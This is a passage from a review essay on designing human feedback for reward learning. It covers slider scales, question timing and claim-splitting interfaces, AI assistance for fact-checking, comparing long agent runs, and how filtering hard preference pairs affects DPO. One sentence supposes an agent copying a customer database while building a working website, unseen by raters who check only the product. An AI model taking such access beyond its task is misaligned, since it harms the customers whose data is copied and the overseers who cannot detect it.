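A choice between two options doesn't show how much a person prefers one of them. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one option, to 1, a strong preference for the other. In their model, people move the slider in proportion to the gap in value, and push it all the way once the gap reaches a threshold that differs from person to person. If the gap is half the largest possible, one person might move the slider halfway and another might move it to the end. The software therefore estimates each person's threshold along with their preferences.

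The researchers compared the slider with a choice that included an "about equal" option. Participants watched videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink and answered ten questions in each format. Eighteen people took part in an experiment with randomly chosen questions, and 14 in one with questions chosen by information gain. The results differed by measure:

- **Prediction:** the software predicted people's answers to ten further questions better if it had learned from the slider (p < 0.001 in both experiments).
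- **Behaviour:** participants did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly differently.
- **Experience:** participants found the slider slightly harder to use (p < 0.01) and no more expressive.

The prediction test may have favoured the slider, because the ten further questions also used one. A rough estimate of someone's preferences is often enough to find the best of the 120 available trajectories, which may explain why the robot's behaviour did not improve. In Wilde and colleagues' simulations, the choice format already reached 97% of the best possible reward after 20 questions chosen by information gain.

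People also place the slider imprecisely. In pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues estimated that positions scattered around the intended one with a standard deviation of 0.35. Someone who means 0.3 would then land between −0.05 and 0.65 about two times in three. The slider has 21 positions, which could in theory convey 4.4 bits, but noise of this size reduces that to at most 0.95 bits if people's intended positions are spread evenly along it. By the same calculation, a three-way answer based on an equally noisy impression conveys about 0.7 bits. The slider would convey less information per second than the three-way question if people took more than about a third longer to answer it, and Wilde and colleagues don't report answer times.

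### Clip length and the order of questions

Christiano and colleagues chose the length of their clips based on how long people took to judge them. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, judging time rose roughly in line with clip length. They chose the shortest clips in this second range, which were the one to two seconds mentioned earlier. They also found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame of video, and that longer Atari clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

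This is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't guarantee accurate answers. People can quickly judge a two-second clip even if it leaves out what matters, such as whether the plate robot puts the plate down gently. A designer could check for this by having people judge some of the same behaviour again in longer clips and counting how often they change their minds.

The order of questions matters too, since always choosing the most informative question may mean jumping between topics. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that these jumps can make people slower and more prone to error, which reduces the benefit of asking fewer questions. They compared three strategies: asking about whatever the robot was least certain of, choosing questions that followed from one another to reduce the teacher's workload, and a hybrid of the two. In a study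 where 26 people taught a small humanoid robot, NAO, they found the hybrid a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing.

To see how much order could matter, suppose the plate robot has three questions about speed and three about the wine glass. Each takes five seconds to answer, plus three seconds whenever the topic changes. The owner needs 45 seconds if the robot alternates between topics, but only 33 if it groups the questions by topic. The alternating order would have to yield 36% more information to be worth the extra time.

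### Who starts the exchange, and when

A robot can ask questions or let people volunteer information. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak et al. (2010) had 24 people teach a robot that asked a question every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when invited. People preferred all three to a robot that never asked, and found a robot that asked questions more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach. But they sometimes ignored its questions, especially ones they thought were bad, and did not enjoy being asked questions constantly.

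Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, studied a robot that learns about household objects, such as whose cup is whose and where it belongs. Eighteen participants aged 19 to 33 wore smart glasses and put away three sets of five objects in a simulated home. With one set they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, with another it asked questions after they had finished tidying, and with the third it asked while they were handling the objects. After each round, they rated the experience on scales from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a greater burden:

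| | Person volunteers information | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Interruption | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Questions from the robot clearly made it easier for people to keep track of what it didn't know, whether it asked during or after the task. Overall workload did not differ significantly, partly because the standard workload scale has no item about wondering what a robot still needs to be told. Asking during the task also reduced the need to recall what had happened, but this result rests on a single item because the three items meant to measure this burden didn't agree with one another. There is only tentative evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive.

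Eleven participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer information. One of the eleven said they would rather be interrupted a few times than worry later about what they had left out. Others preferred to finish tidying and then answer in comfort. An average rating doesn't show these differences, so it might help if a home robot let people postpone a question. Hu and colleagues compared only people's experiences, so their results don't show which approach gave the robot the most accurate or complete information.

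In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (October 2026), Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues had people sort crates in virtual reality while a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth. Participants gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance" from others. The question popped up after every third delivery for 21 participants, while the other 23 could open it whenever they wanted.

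People who received prompts gave 9.2 answers on average, compared with 5.2 for people who did not. They did not report a clearly higher mental workload or take clearly longer over each answer. But because they gave nearly twice as many answers and spent a similar time on each, they must have spent nearly twice as long answering in total, although the researchers conclude that prompts produce more data without extra effort. The estimate of the difference in workload is also imprecise, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

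Prompted answers were 93% positive, while unprompted answers were 78% positive. This suggests that people gave an average of roughly 0.6 negative answers when prompted and 1.2 when not, even though they gave fewer answers overall when unprompted. In a questionnaire after the session, people rated how safe they had felt. Their unprompted answers matched these ratings, while their prompted answers matched them much less well. There was weaker evidence that unprompted answers tracked how close the robot had come to colliding with them.

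Feedback that people start themselves therefore seems better at capturing their worries. We can't tell whether the individual answers were more accurate, because the questionnaire measured only how safe people felt over the whole session. Silence is also ambiguous, since someone who never opens the pop-up may be content or just busy. The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. A robot could combine the two methods by letting people object at any time and occasionally asking about moments when they didn't.

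Coroiu and colleagues point out that the timing and wording of the prompts may have encouraged positive answers. The prompts appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people may have been pleased with it. The robot also always stopped before a collision, so its distance was technically "sufficient" even when it came uncomfortably close. Asking whether the robot had made people uneasy might have produced different answers at the same moments.

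### Wording and training that match the choice model

Even a clear question such as "Which clip is better?" can have two meanings. Suppose that in one clip the plate robot's arm starts right next to the wine glass and moves away as well as it can. In another, it starts far from the glass and drifts needlessly towards it, but never gets as close as in the first clip. Someone who judges what happens in the clips will prefer the second, while someone who judges the robot's decisions will prefer the first. Both people may want the same thing from the robot, but software that assumes the wrong meaning will misinterpret their answers.

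Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether researchers can get people's answers to match the choice model that the software uses. In three separate studies, they showed people the quantities in the choice model, trained people to follow a particular model, and changed the wording of the question. Each approach brought people's answers significantly closer to the intended model. Showing people the quantities is hard in practice because calculating them requires knowing the reward function that the software is meant to learn, but training people and changing the wording don't require this.

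Instructions can improve or distort measurement, depending on what they change. The researchers aimed to change how people turn their wishes into answers without changing the wishes themselves. If the plate robot's owner learns that the question is about the arm's decisions and not its starting position, the software can interpret the owner's answers correctly. This is like telling someone whether to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

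Training distorts people's answers when it discourages them from reporting something they care about. Suppose the software describes each of the robot's reaches only by its speed and its distance from the glass, and the owner learns to add up the two. An owner who also dislikes jerky movements may then ignore jerkiness when answering. Their answers will be more consistent and fit the choice model better, but the robot won't learn to move smoothly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors were an extreme case, since their instructions told them what to prefer.

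A better fit to the choice model therefore can't show by itself that training has worked. A fairer test would be to train one group and not another, let the software learn from each, and ask people to judge the resulting behaviour without reference to the model. If the trained people are happier with their robots, the training has helped them express what they want.

Training also does not always make people agree. The three psychiatrists described earlier still applied different standards after practising together, and only interviews revealed why. Asking people to explain a few practice answers may therefore expose misunderstandings that instructions alone would miss.

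### Showing people what the robot believes

Some participants in the smart-glasses study were unsure what the robot had learned from them. One complained that after an answer, the robot said it had remembered but didn't say what. If a robot states its current belief, people can correct it or move on to something new.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, tested such statements in a setting where the person composes the comparisons. Letting the person choose the comparison can be efficient because they already know the answer. Suppose the plate robot considers every ideal speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely, and its owner wants 1 m/s. A robot that picks its own question can expect at most one bit from a two-way answer. But the owner can say that 2 m/s is better than 3, which gives the robot two bits because it rules out every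 ideal above 2.5 m/s and leaves a quarter of the range.

If the owner's partner has already taught the robot that the ideal is below 2.5 m/s, the robot learns nothing from the same comparison. In simulations with four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's lessons, the robot needed nearly 40% more rounds than with teachers who always knew its current belief. Mirenzi and Admoni had the robot begin each teacher's turn with an example of what it believed. In one version, the robot summarised its belief. In the other, it estimated what the teacher thought it knew and chose the true statement that would correct the most errors in the teacher's view. In simulation, the targeted statements closed about half of the gap between the two groups of teachers.

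They then recruited 101 people online to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. They taught eight rounds without statements, eight with summaries and eight with targeted statements. The robot ended up closer to the correct preferences with targeted statements than with summaries or no statements, but the effects were small. The standardised difference between targeted statements and no statements was 0.30. If the differences follow a bell curve, that would mean about 62% of people did better with targeted statements.

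The final result also includes the co-teacher's lessons. When the researchers counted only the improvement during participants' own turns, targeted statements still beat no statements but weren't significantly better than summaries. A plain summary of the robot's belief may therefore give people most of the benefit. Participants rated how mentally demanding each version was, but the paper doesn't report those ratings, so it's unclear whether the statements made teaching more tiring.

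The study with people doesn't show that composing comparisons works better than answering the robot's comparisons, because the paper doesn't report results from the two conditions in which the robot chose the questions. All participants also had a picture of the correct table setting in front of them, but someone who is still working out what they want may find it easier to react to two options than to invent them.

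## How can comparisons of long texts be made easier to judge?

A clip of a robot takes a few seconds to watch, while two answers from a language model can take minutes to read. Suppose a model writes two 400-word plans for a weekend in Rome. At 240 words a minute, an annotator needs more than three minutes to read both and about a second to click. Reading takes almost all the time, so simplifying the question itself saves very little.

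Each plan also contains dozens of claims. One may have better restaurants and the other a shorter route, and the annotator has to remember both or keep looking back. A plan may include a museum on a day when it is closed, which the annotator won't notice without checking. The request may also leave out that the user is travelling with a toddler, which would rule out a plan with eight churches.

People's choices between texts are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If people picked a side both times and their errors were independent, 68% agreement would mean that each answer matched their usual preference at most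 80% of the time on average. A better display can remove only the inconsistency that comes from difficulty in reading and comparing the texts.

### Splitting answers into claims

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, designed an interface to help annotators find the differences between two responses. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping to the original words where possible. A sentence about someone who "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and another about directing.
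2. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation. The less relevant a claim is, the lighter the grey of its text.
3. The software draws a line between similar claims in the two responses and labels it with a keyword.

The original texts stay on the screen, and annotators can open or close the list of claims with a button. In the Rome example, a line labelled "Sunday lunch" might connect the two plans' restaurants, so the annotator wouldn't have to search for them.

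#### The simulation

Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated annotators. A language model scored the helpfulness of whole responses or single claims from 0 to 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into choices, with $\beta$ ranging from 0 to 10. They used 50 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of people's choices between language-model responses, and left out responses of fewer than five sentences, pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. Judging claims was more accurate than judging whole texts when $\beta$ was below 2, and the version with both ranking and linking was the most accurate at every value of $\beta$.

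Part of this advantage may be an artefact of the scoring. The paper describes a response's score as the average of its claims' scores, but the formula adds them up. Suppose two responses have 15 claims each, with an average score of 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. The gap between the sums is 1.5, while the gap between the averages is 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the simulated annotator picks the better response 82% of the time using sums, but 52% using averages. Adding up the scores has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$, the annotator's reliability, by 15. If the software did this, the simulation can't show that claims are easier to judge.

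#### The study with people

The stronger evidence comes from a study that recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each participant compared five pairs of responses in DxHF and five in a plain interface that showed only the two texts. For each pair, they chose the more helpful response and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the choice recorded in HH-RLHF.

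People chose correctly 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain interface (p = 0.03), but took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. If all pairs are equally hard and errors are random, each answer provides 0.078 bits about the correct choice with DxHF and 0.039 with the plain interface. This doubling makes up for the extra time if a plain comparison takes more than 18 seconds, as reading two responses of this length usually does. If a plain comparison takes a minute, DxHF yields about 50% more information per minute.

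The benefit was larger for people who were less sure of themselves. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher with DxHF among the 138 participants who remained after the researchers excluded those who had rated their certainty as 5. If the researchers dropped all of the excluded participants' answers, those 22 people must have done about six points worse with DxHF. With only five answers per person, that difference could easily be chance. Many participants said they would use DxHF for complicated questions and the plain interface for simple ones, so it may be better to keep the list of claims closed until someone asks for it.

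These results come from only ten pairs, and "correct" means matching somebody else's preference, so an annotator who reads carefully but wants something different from a response counts as wrong. A follow-up study with 36 people tested which feature helped. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the grey shading. Each version received 108 answers, so the full interface had only one more correct answer than the version without links and four more than the version without shading.

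Shi and colleagues consider the interface unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people might stop reading the text as a whole. The interface also doesn't check facts, so an annotator would find the claim that the museum opens on Mondays more easily but still wouldn't know that it was false.

### Comparing several outputs at once

Asking about more than two outputs at once can also get more from an annotator's time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that arranges clips of a simulated robot in a circular tree, with similar clips on neighbouring branches. The annotator picks two groups and chooses the better one, and the software records several pairwise preferences from that one answer.

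Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each to teach a robot to hop. They supplied 87% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of these were wrong according to the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robots they trained with groups also earned 61% more reward on average, but with so few participants the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the pairwise interface easier to use, and the one who trained the best robot said comparing groups was more mentally demanding.

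The increase in preferences overstates the gain, because preferences from one answer contain overlapping information. In simulations where every method supplied the same number of preferences, groups selected by the software led to worse results than single pairs. Groups selected by a simulated user who knew the true reward did slightly better than pairs, but not significantly.

This interface relies on people taking in a group quickly. People can see at a glance that eight clips show a robot falling over, but they can't take in eight travel plans that quickly. Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would scale to language models.

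Ranking is more practical for text. As Shi and colleagues note, annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, could rank all the responses to a prompt. Reading four 400-word plans once takes just under seven minutes, and ranking them gives six pairwise preferences. Comparing the six pairs separately would take 20 minutes of reading if the annotator read both texts each time. In practice the saving would be smaller, because people would have to reread parts of the plans to rank them.

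### One verdict or several

DxHF splits up the texts, but annotators still give a single verdict. A designer could split up the verdict too, by asking which plan is more accurate, which is cheaper and which has the better route. The extra questions take little time once the annotator has read both plans. If reading takes 200 seconds and each answer takes five, asking five questions instead of one adds about 10% to the total time.

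*SpeechCritic* (2026) describes a test of how well answers to such questions predict an overall verdict, using recordings of speech. Giving equal weight to people's answers about five qualities predicted the majority's verdict about 92% of the time. The figure was 83% for a set of English–Spanish comparisons, on which people agreed less. The researchers excluded comparisons without a clear overall majority, which were probably the hardest to predict. When the five answers predict the verdict this well, a designer who needs only the verdict gains little by asking for them. They are more useful to a learner that has to work out why people prefer one option.

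Separate questions can also make judgments worse. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged texts whose quality the researchers had varied. Overall comparisons identified the better texts more reliably than expert-written rubrics (lists of criteria) and took less time. The result held for annotators with different levels of experience. Even so, annotators preferred the higher-quality text only 67% of the time. Annotators usually apply a rubric to one text at a time, so part of the advantage of comparisons may come from seeing two texts together. A rubric can also omit something that readers notice.

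Splitting texts may suit automated judges better. In *Evalet* (2025), a language model judged fragments of responses by the function each served. It identified the better of two responses 80% of the time, compared with 76% when it rated whole responses. These figures don't show whether people would benefit.

It makes sense to ask about correctness separately, because a factual error and a dislike of the style call for different treatment. Annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, judged whether each response was correct and also compared the two responses. Better instructions raised the rate of unanimous agreement on correctness from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. Annotators need to read new instructions only once, so the change takes little of their time. It is an improvement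 if the higher agreement reflects better judgment, but the annotators could also have learned to make the same mistakes.

### Explaining what the user wanted

Annotators sometimes disagree because they imagine different users. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) describes two people who judged search results about an airport near Paris. One accepted texts about the cost of getting there, while the other required a text to give at least the airport's position relative to the city. Some texts that earlier annotators had marked irrelevant were perfectly relevant under another reading of the query. More time or a clearer layout wouldn't have settled such disagreements.

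*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) proposes adding a short set of follow-up questions and answers to an unclear request. For the Rome trip, one pair might be "Who is travelling?" and "Two adults and a toddler." It found that such context can make evaluators agree more and substantially change how often each model wins. Forty words of context take ten seconds to read, 5% of the time needed to read the two plans.

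However, the context in that work was synthetic. If a designer invents the toddler, the annotator's answer shows which plan suits a family with a toddler, but the person who sent the request may have been travelling alone. A learner should therefore store the context with the answer. Otherwise, it will treat a preference that holds for one kind of user as a general one.

A designer would do best to show annotators the few facts that affect the choice, rather than the entire conversation. *Context Does Matter* (2024) examined how much of a conversation annotators should see before they judge a system's reply. When the user's latest message was incomplete, annotators who saw only that turn rated more replies as relevant than those who also saw earlier turns. But annotators agreed more on how useful a reply was when they saw a more focused context.

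### Help from another model

Annotators can find out that the museum is closed only by checking, and a language model can do some of the checking. But annotators may follow its advice even when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation may lead people to always defer to the AI assistant.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how the form of help affects this. People recruited online judged whether single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of the assistant's output. Each group had about 72 people.

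The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its own verdicts were right for only 60.5% of these. Separating the sentences it got right from those it got wrong shows what each form of help did:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
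| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| The same, with a confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower than without help |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Evidence alone improved people's judgments when the assistant was right and didn't mislead them when the assistant was wrong. It was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%, though the separate figures in the table imply about 67% without help, so the true gain may be nearer six points. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the assistant was right, but they also accepted its mistakes. People who saw two opposing arguments may have ignored both.

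By the same calculation as for DxHF, evidence made each answer 1.5 to 1.8 times as informative, so it would be worth showing if it lengthened the task by less than about half. It might save time, since people wouldn't have to search for sources. The effect on time is unknown because Jain and colleagues give only an average speed for all ten groups, roughly 14 sentences an hour. At that speed, over four minutes a sentence, checking 20 claims in each of two plans would take nearly three hours.

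Choosing which sentences people checked saved more work. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict wherever it was confident and sent people only the other 280 of 1,918 sentences (15%). Overall accuracy was 91.3% when several people judged each of these with the help of evidence, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

By a later round, the same pool of people had had practice, and their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A designer who tests an assistant only on newcomers may therefore keep using it after it has started to make answers worse.

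Sentences known to be true or false suit this kind of test well. A preference query, however, is meant to find out what the person values, and if an assistant recommends one of the two plans, the answer may reflect that recommendation instead. Written critiques that only point out flaws are less intrusive, but a critic can miss a flaw or invent one. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which CriticGPT, a model that writes such critiques, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. For preference queries, it is probably safer for the assistant to mark factual errors, link to the evidence and leave the choice to the annotator.

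### Judging long agent runs

All these difficulties grow when the options are the work of AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents ran for a few minutes to more than 19 hours. The interviewees typically took between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of a run. At that pace, comparing two runs could take an annotator from one hour to more than four.

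Little research has tested whether people can tell which of two long runs is better, or how to help them do it. The closest user studies examine how people review one run at a time.

Suh and colleagues built a display that shows an agent's run as a tree, with branches for the options the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with this display and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer, for 20 minutes each. The runs had produced an average of 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. With the tree, participants reported a lower workload (a median of 8.8 instead of 12.0 on a 20-point scale) and a better understanding of the agent's decisions. These are participants' own ratings, and a clear display can make people feel that they understand a run without making their judgments more accurate. Some participants found the two interfaces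 equally useful for deciding whether the findings answered their research question.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy in *AgentGUI*. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With a new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. The old display's average would be about 84% without one participant who scored 50% with it. Saving time while reducing errors is a better result than DxHF's, but the task was easier. Every question had a definite answer, and participants received guidance on where to look. Someone comparing two runs, by contrast, first has to work out which of thousands of steps matter.

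Another option is for raters to compare only what the agents produced, without reading the transcripts of their runs. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), raters saw two agents' products for the same task, along with the original brief, the criteria and a short list of things to try. They didn't know how the researchers had configured each agent. Raters can then spend a few minutes using the products instead of hours reading, which is reasonable if only the product matters. But an agent may have copied a customer database to test a website that works perfectly, and raters who see only the website wouldn't know.

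In *AgentLens* (2026), a language model compares two coding agents on one dimension at a time, such as tool use or how well they followed instructions. It relies mainly on an earlier written review of each run and consults the full record only to verify details. A person could work the same way and read two short reviews in a few minutes, but they would miss anything the reviews left out. Like the people who saw the fact-checking assistant's verdicts, they might also accept a reviewer's conclusion too readily. Reviews for human readers could quote the relevant steps and leave out the verdict, though nobody seems to have tested this on long runs.

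## When do easy questions mislead the learner?

Easier questions usually get more reliable answers, but they can still leave the learner worse off. They may omit the comparisons the trained system most depends on. The software's estimate of what a person finds easy may also be wrong. People may answer quickly and confidently for a bad reason, and their answers may have no effect on what the system does.

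### Leaving out the close calls

Training changes which comparisons matter. In the usual form of RLHF, a trained model produces each output with a probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{start}} \times e^{r/\lambda}$$

where $P_{\text{start}}$ is the output's probability before training, $r$ is its score from the reward model, and a smaller $\lambda$ lets training change the model more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a model's travel plans are poor and score 0, 9% are good and score 4, and 1% are excellent and score 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training leaves 0.2% poor plans, 55% good ones and 45% excellent ones. Before training, only about one random pair in 550 compares a good plan with an excellent one. After training, about half of all pairs do. If a designer has removed these comparisons because annotators found them hard, the reward model has little to go on where it matters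 most.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this with a theoretical analysis of over-optimisation, in which outputs get worse as training raises their scores. Over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in scoring the best outputs, and a reward model that ranks those outputs accurately is good enough to guide training.

If two plans are hard to compare because they are about equally good, the pair is safe to drop, since picking the wrong plan does little harm. But a pair can also be hard because the annotator would have to look up a museum's opening hours, and then one plan may be much worse than the other. A filter based on how often people hesitate removes both kinds of pair.

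#### Do hard pairs help language models?

Most experiments on this question use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The model's implicit score for a response depends on how much more likely the response has become since training began.

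Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of a dataset and classed pairs in the other half as hard if the models predicted the recorded preferences poorly. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, raised a Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%. On a smaller dataset, keeping 64% of pairs worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters and keeping 81% worked best for one with 14 billion, so larger models could make use of harder pairs.

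Gao and colleagues also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, so they concluded that mislabelling wasn't the main problem. But the test only rules out labels that are mostly wrong. If the labels were close to random, they would still be close to random after being reversed.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They subtracted the rejected response's implicit score from the preferred one's and kept only the 10% of pairs with the lowest differences, which could be negative. Gao and colleagues used nearly the same measure of difficulty but dropped the hard pairs. On four datasets, including UltraFeedback, the hardest 10% gave length-corrected win rates 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points higher than a random 10%.

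The conflict could arise because Qi and colleagues scored the pairs with a different model, trained a different model on them, and kept far fewer pairs. It's also unclear whether they compared hard pairs directly with easy ones. They credit one baseline to a 2025 paper by Gao and others, but their description of it doesn't match the filter above.

Their theoretical argument has the same flaw as volume removal, because it assumes that the least predictable answers carry the most information. Their results for reward models are more useful, because they show how the choice of pairs affects what a model learns to judge:

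| Training data | Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons: random 10% / hardest 10% | Accuracy on reasoning: random 10% / hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 52% / 63% | 56% / 55% |
| Skywork | 64% / 78% | 63% / 61% |
| UltraFeedback | 60% / 64% | 69% / 69% |
| RLHFlow | 69% / 71% | 76% / 70% |

Training on hard pairs made the reward models better at difficult chat comparisons, as the coverage argument predicts. But on three of the four datasets it made them worse at reasoning, so keeping only hard pairs leaves gaps in coverage too.

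Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, offer a possible reconciliation. They found that DPO did worse on pairs with similar ratings, perhaps because training on two similar responses can make both less likely. They therefore used DPO only on the easier pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred response in each of the 7,387 hardest pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% on one benchmark but lowered its win rate from 20.4% to 16.6% on another.

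Imitation doesn't use the rejected response, so this gain doesn't show that the close judgments were worth collecting. If both responses are about equally good, a designer might do nearly as well by imitating either one without asking anyone to compare them.

Pang and colleagues also tested the filter that drops hard pairs. It raised the Llama model's raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, both rates rose, though they acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. Dropping hard pairs may therefore raise win rates partly by making answers longer.

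None of this is direct evidence about pairs that people find hard. Language models supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and the researchers defined difficulty by models' scores or ratings. A person might find it easy to choose between two responses that a model ranks in the wrong order.

In a simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the learned reward model got worse as the researchers replaced more of the clear comparisons with ones where either answer was almost equally likely. This shows that a clear answer is more useful than an ambiguous one, but not that the learner would do better if ambiguous answers were filtered out. A strict filter could also leave little data, since *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports that most training pairs have nearly equal rewards.

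Ji, He and Gu, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, matched DPO's performance with about half as many labels by choosing which pairs to ask about. But always leaving out the same kind of pair can harm learning. CLARIFY, for example, did worse when it queried only the clearest pairs. A designer could choose most questions for ease but reserve some for close comparisons among the system's best current outputs, and give annotators more time and help with those.

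### Misjudging how reliable the person is

Information gain favours questions that the choice model predicts people will answer reliably, so it depends on the assumed value of $\beta$. Suppose the plate robot's software assumes a $\beta$ of 5, but the owner's is really 1. Two reaches differ by half a unit in value, and the software assigns each a 50% chance of being the one the owner prefers. It predicts a correct answer 92% of the time and a gain of 0.61 bits. In reality the owner answers correctly only 62% of the time, and the answer provides 0.04 bits.

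Software that overestimates $\beta$ will also give the answer too much weight. If two hypotheses predict opposite preferences and the gap is one unit, a single answer multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 if the software assumes a $\beta$ of 1, but 148 if it assumes 5, so one mistaken answer can make it almost certain of the wrong preference. If it assumes 1 when the true value is 5, it will usually still learn the right preference, but it needs five correct answers to become as certain.

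Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found this asymmetry in simulations where people taught a robot which colours of cell to prefer on a grid. Overestimating $\beta$ made the learned behaviour much worse, while underestimating it did less harm. They also proved that when a person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice given their true values falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the person always picks the best option, their true values remain among the best explanations of their choices at any $\beta$. They therefore advise erring towards a low $\beta$.

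This advice applies only to interpreting answers, because the questions in those simulations were random. If the software also uses the estimate of $\beta$ to choose questions, a low estimate can make them much less informative. In the single-attribute example, the best gap was 2.4 divided by $\beta$. If the designer assumes a quarter of the true $\beta$, the gap is four times too wide and the question gives 1.4% of the possible Fisher information, compared with 19% if the designer assumes four times the true value.

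Ghosal and colleagues' results for software that chooses between types of question support the same conclusion. In one simulation, people were far more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations, and the default $\beta$ of 1 greatly underestimated the reliability of their comparisons. Using the correct values of $\beta$ to select questions made a large difference. A designer might therefore select questions with the best available estimate of $\beta$ and interpret the answers with a somewhat lower one.

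Ghosal and colleagues then gave seven people five reward functions. For each one, the participants answered five comparisons and gave five demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls. The researchers estimated each $\beta$ from four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. The estimates improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the software could choose whether to ask for a comparison or a demonstration.

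In that study, the researchers could estimate $\beta$ because they knew what participants were supposed to want. When people follow their own preferences, someone who chooses erratically looks the same as someone whose preferences are weak. Differences in reliability between types of question are easier to estimate, because the same values should explain a person's answers to each type. Basu and colleagues estimated these differences in their pilot, and the 2024 response-time study of food choices in effect fitted a separate $\beta$ for each participant.

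### Confident answers for a bad reason

Adjusting $\beta$ can't correct every systematic error. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting $\beta$ helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even when fitting $\beta$ helped, the learner often did much worse than one given the exact bias.

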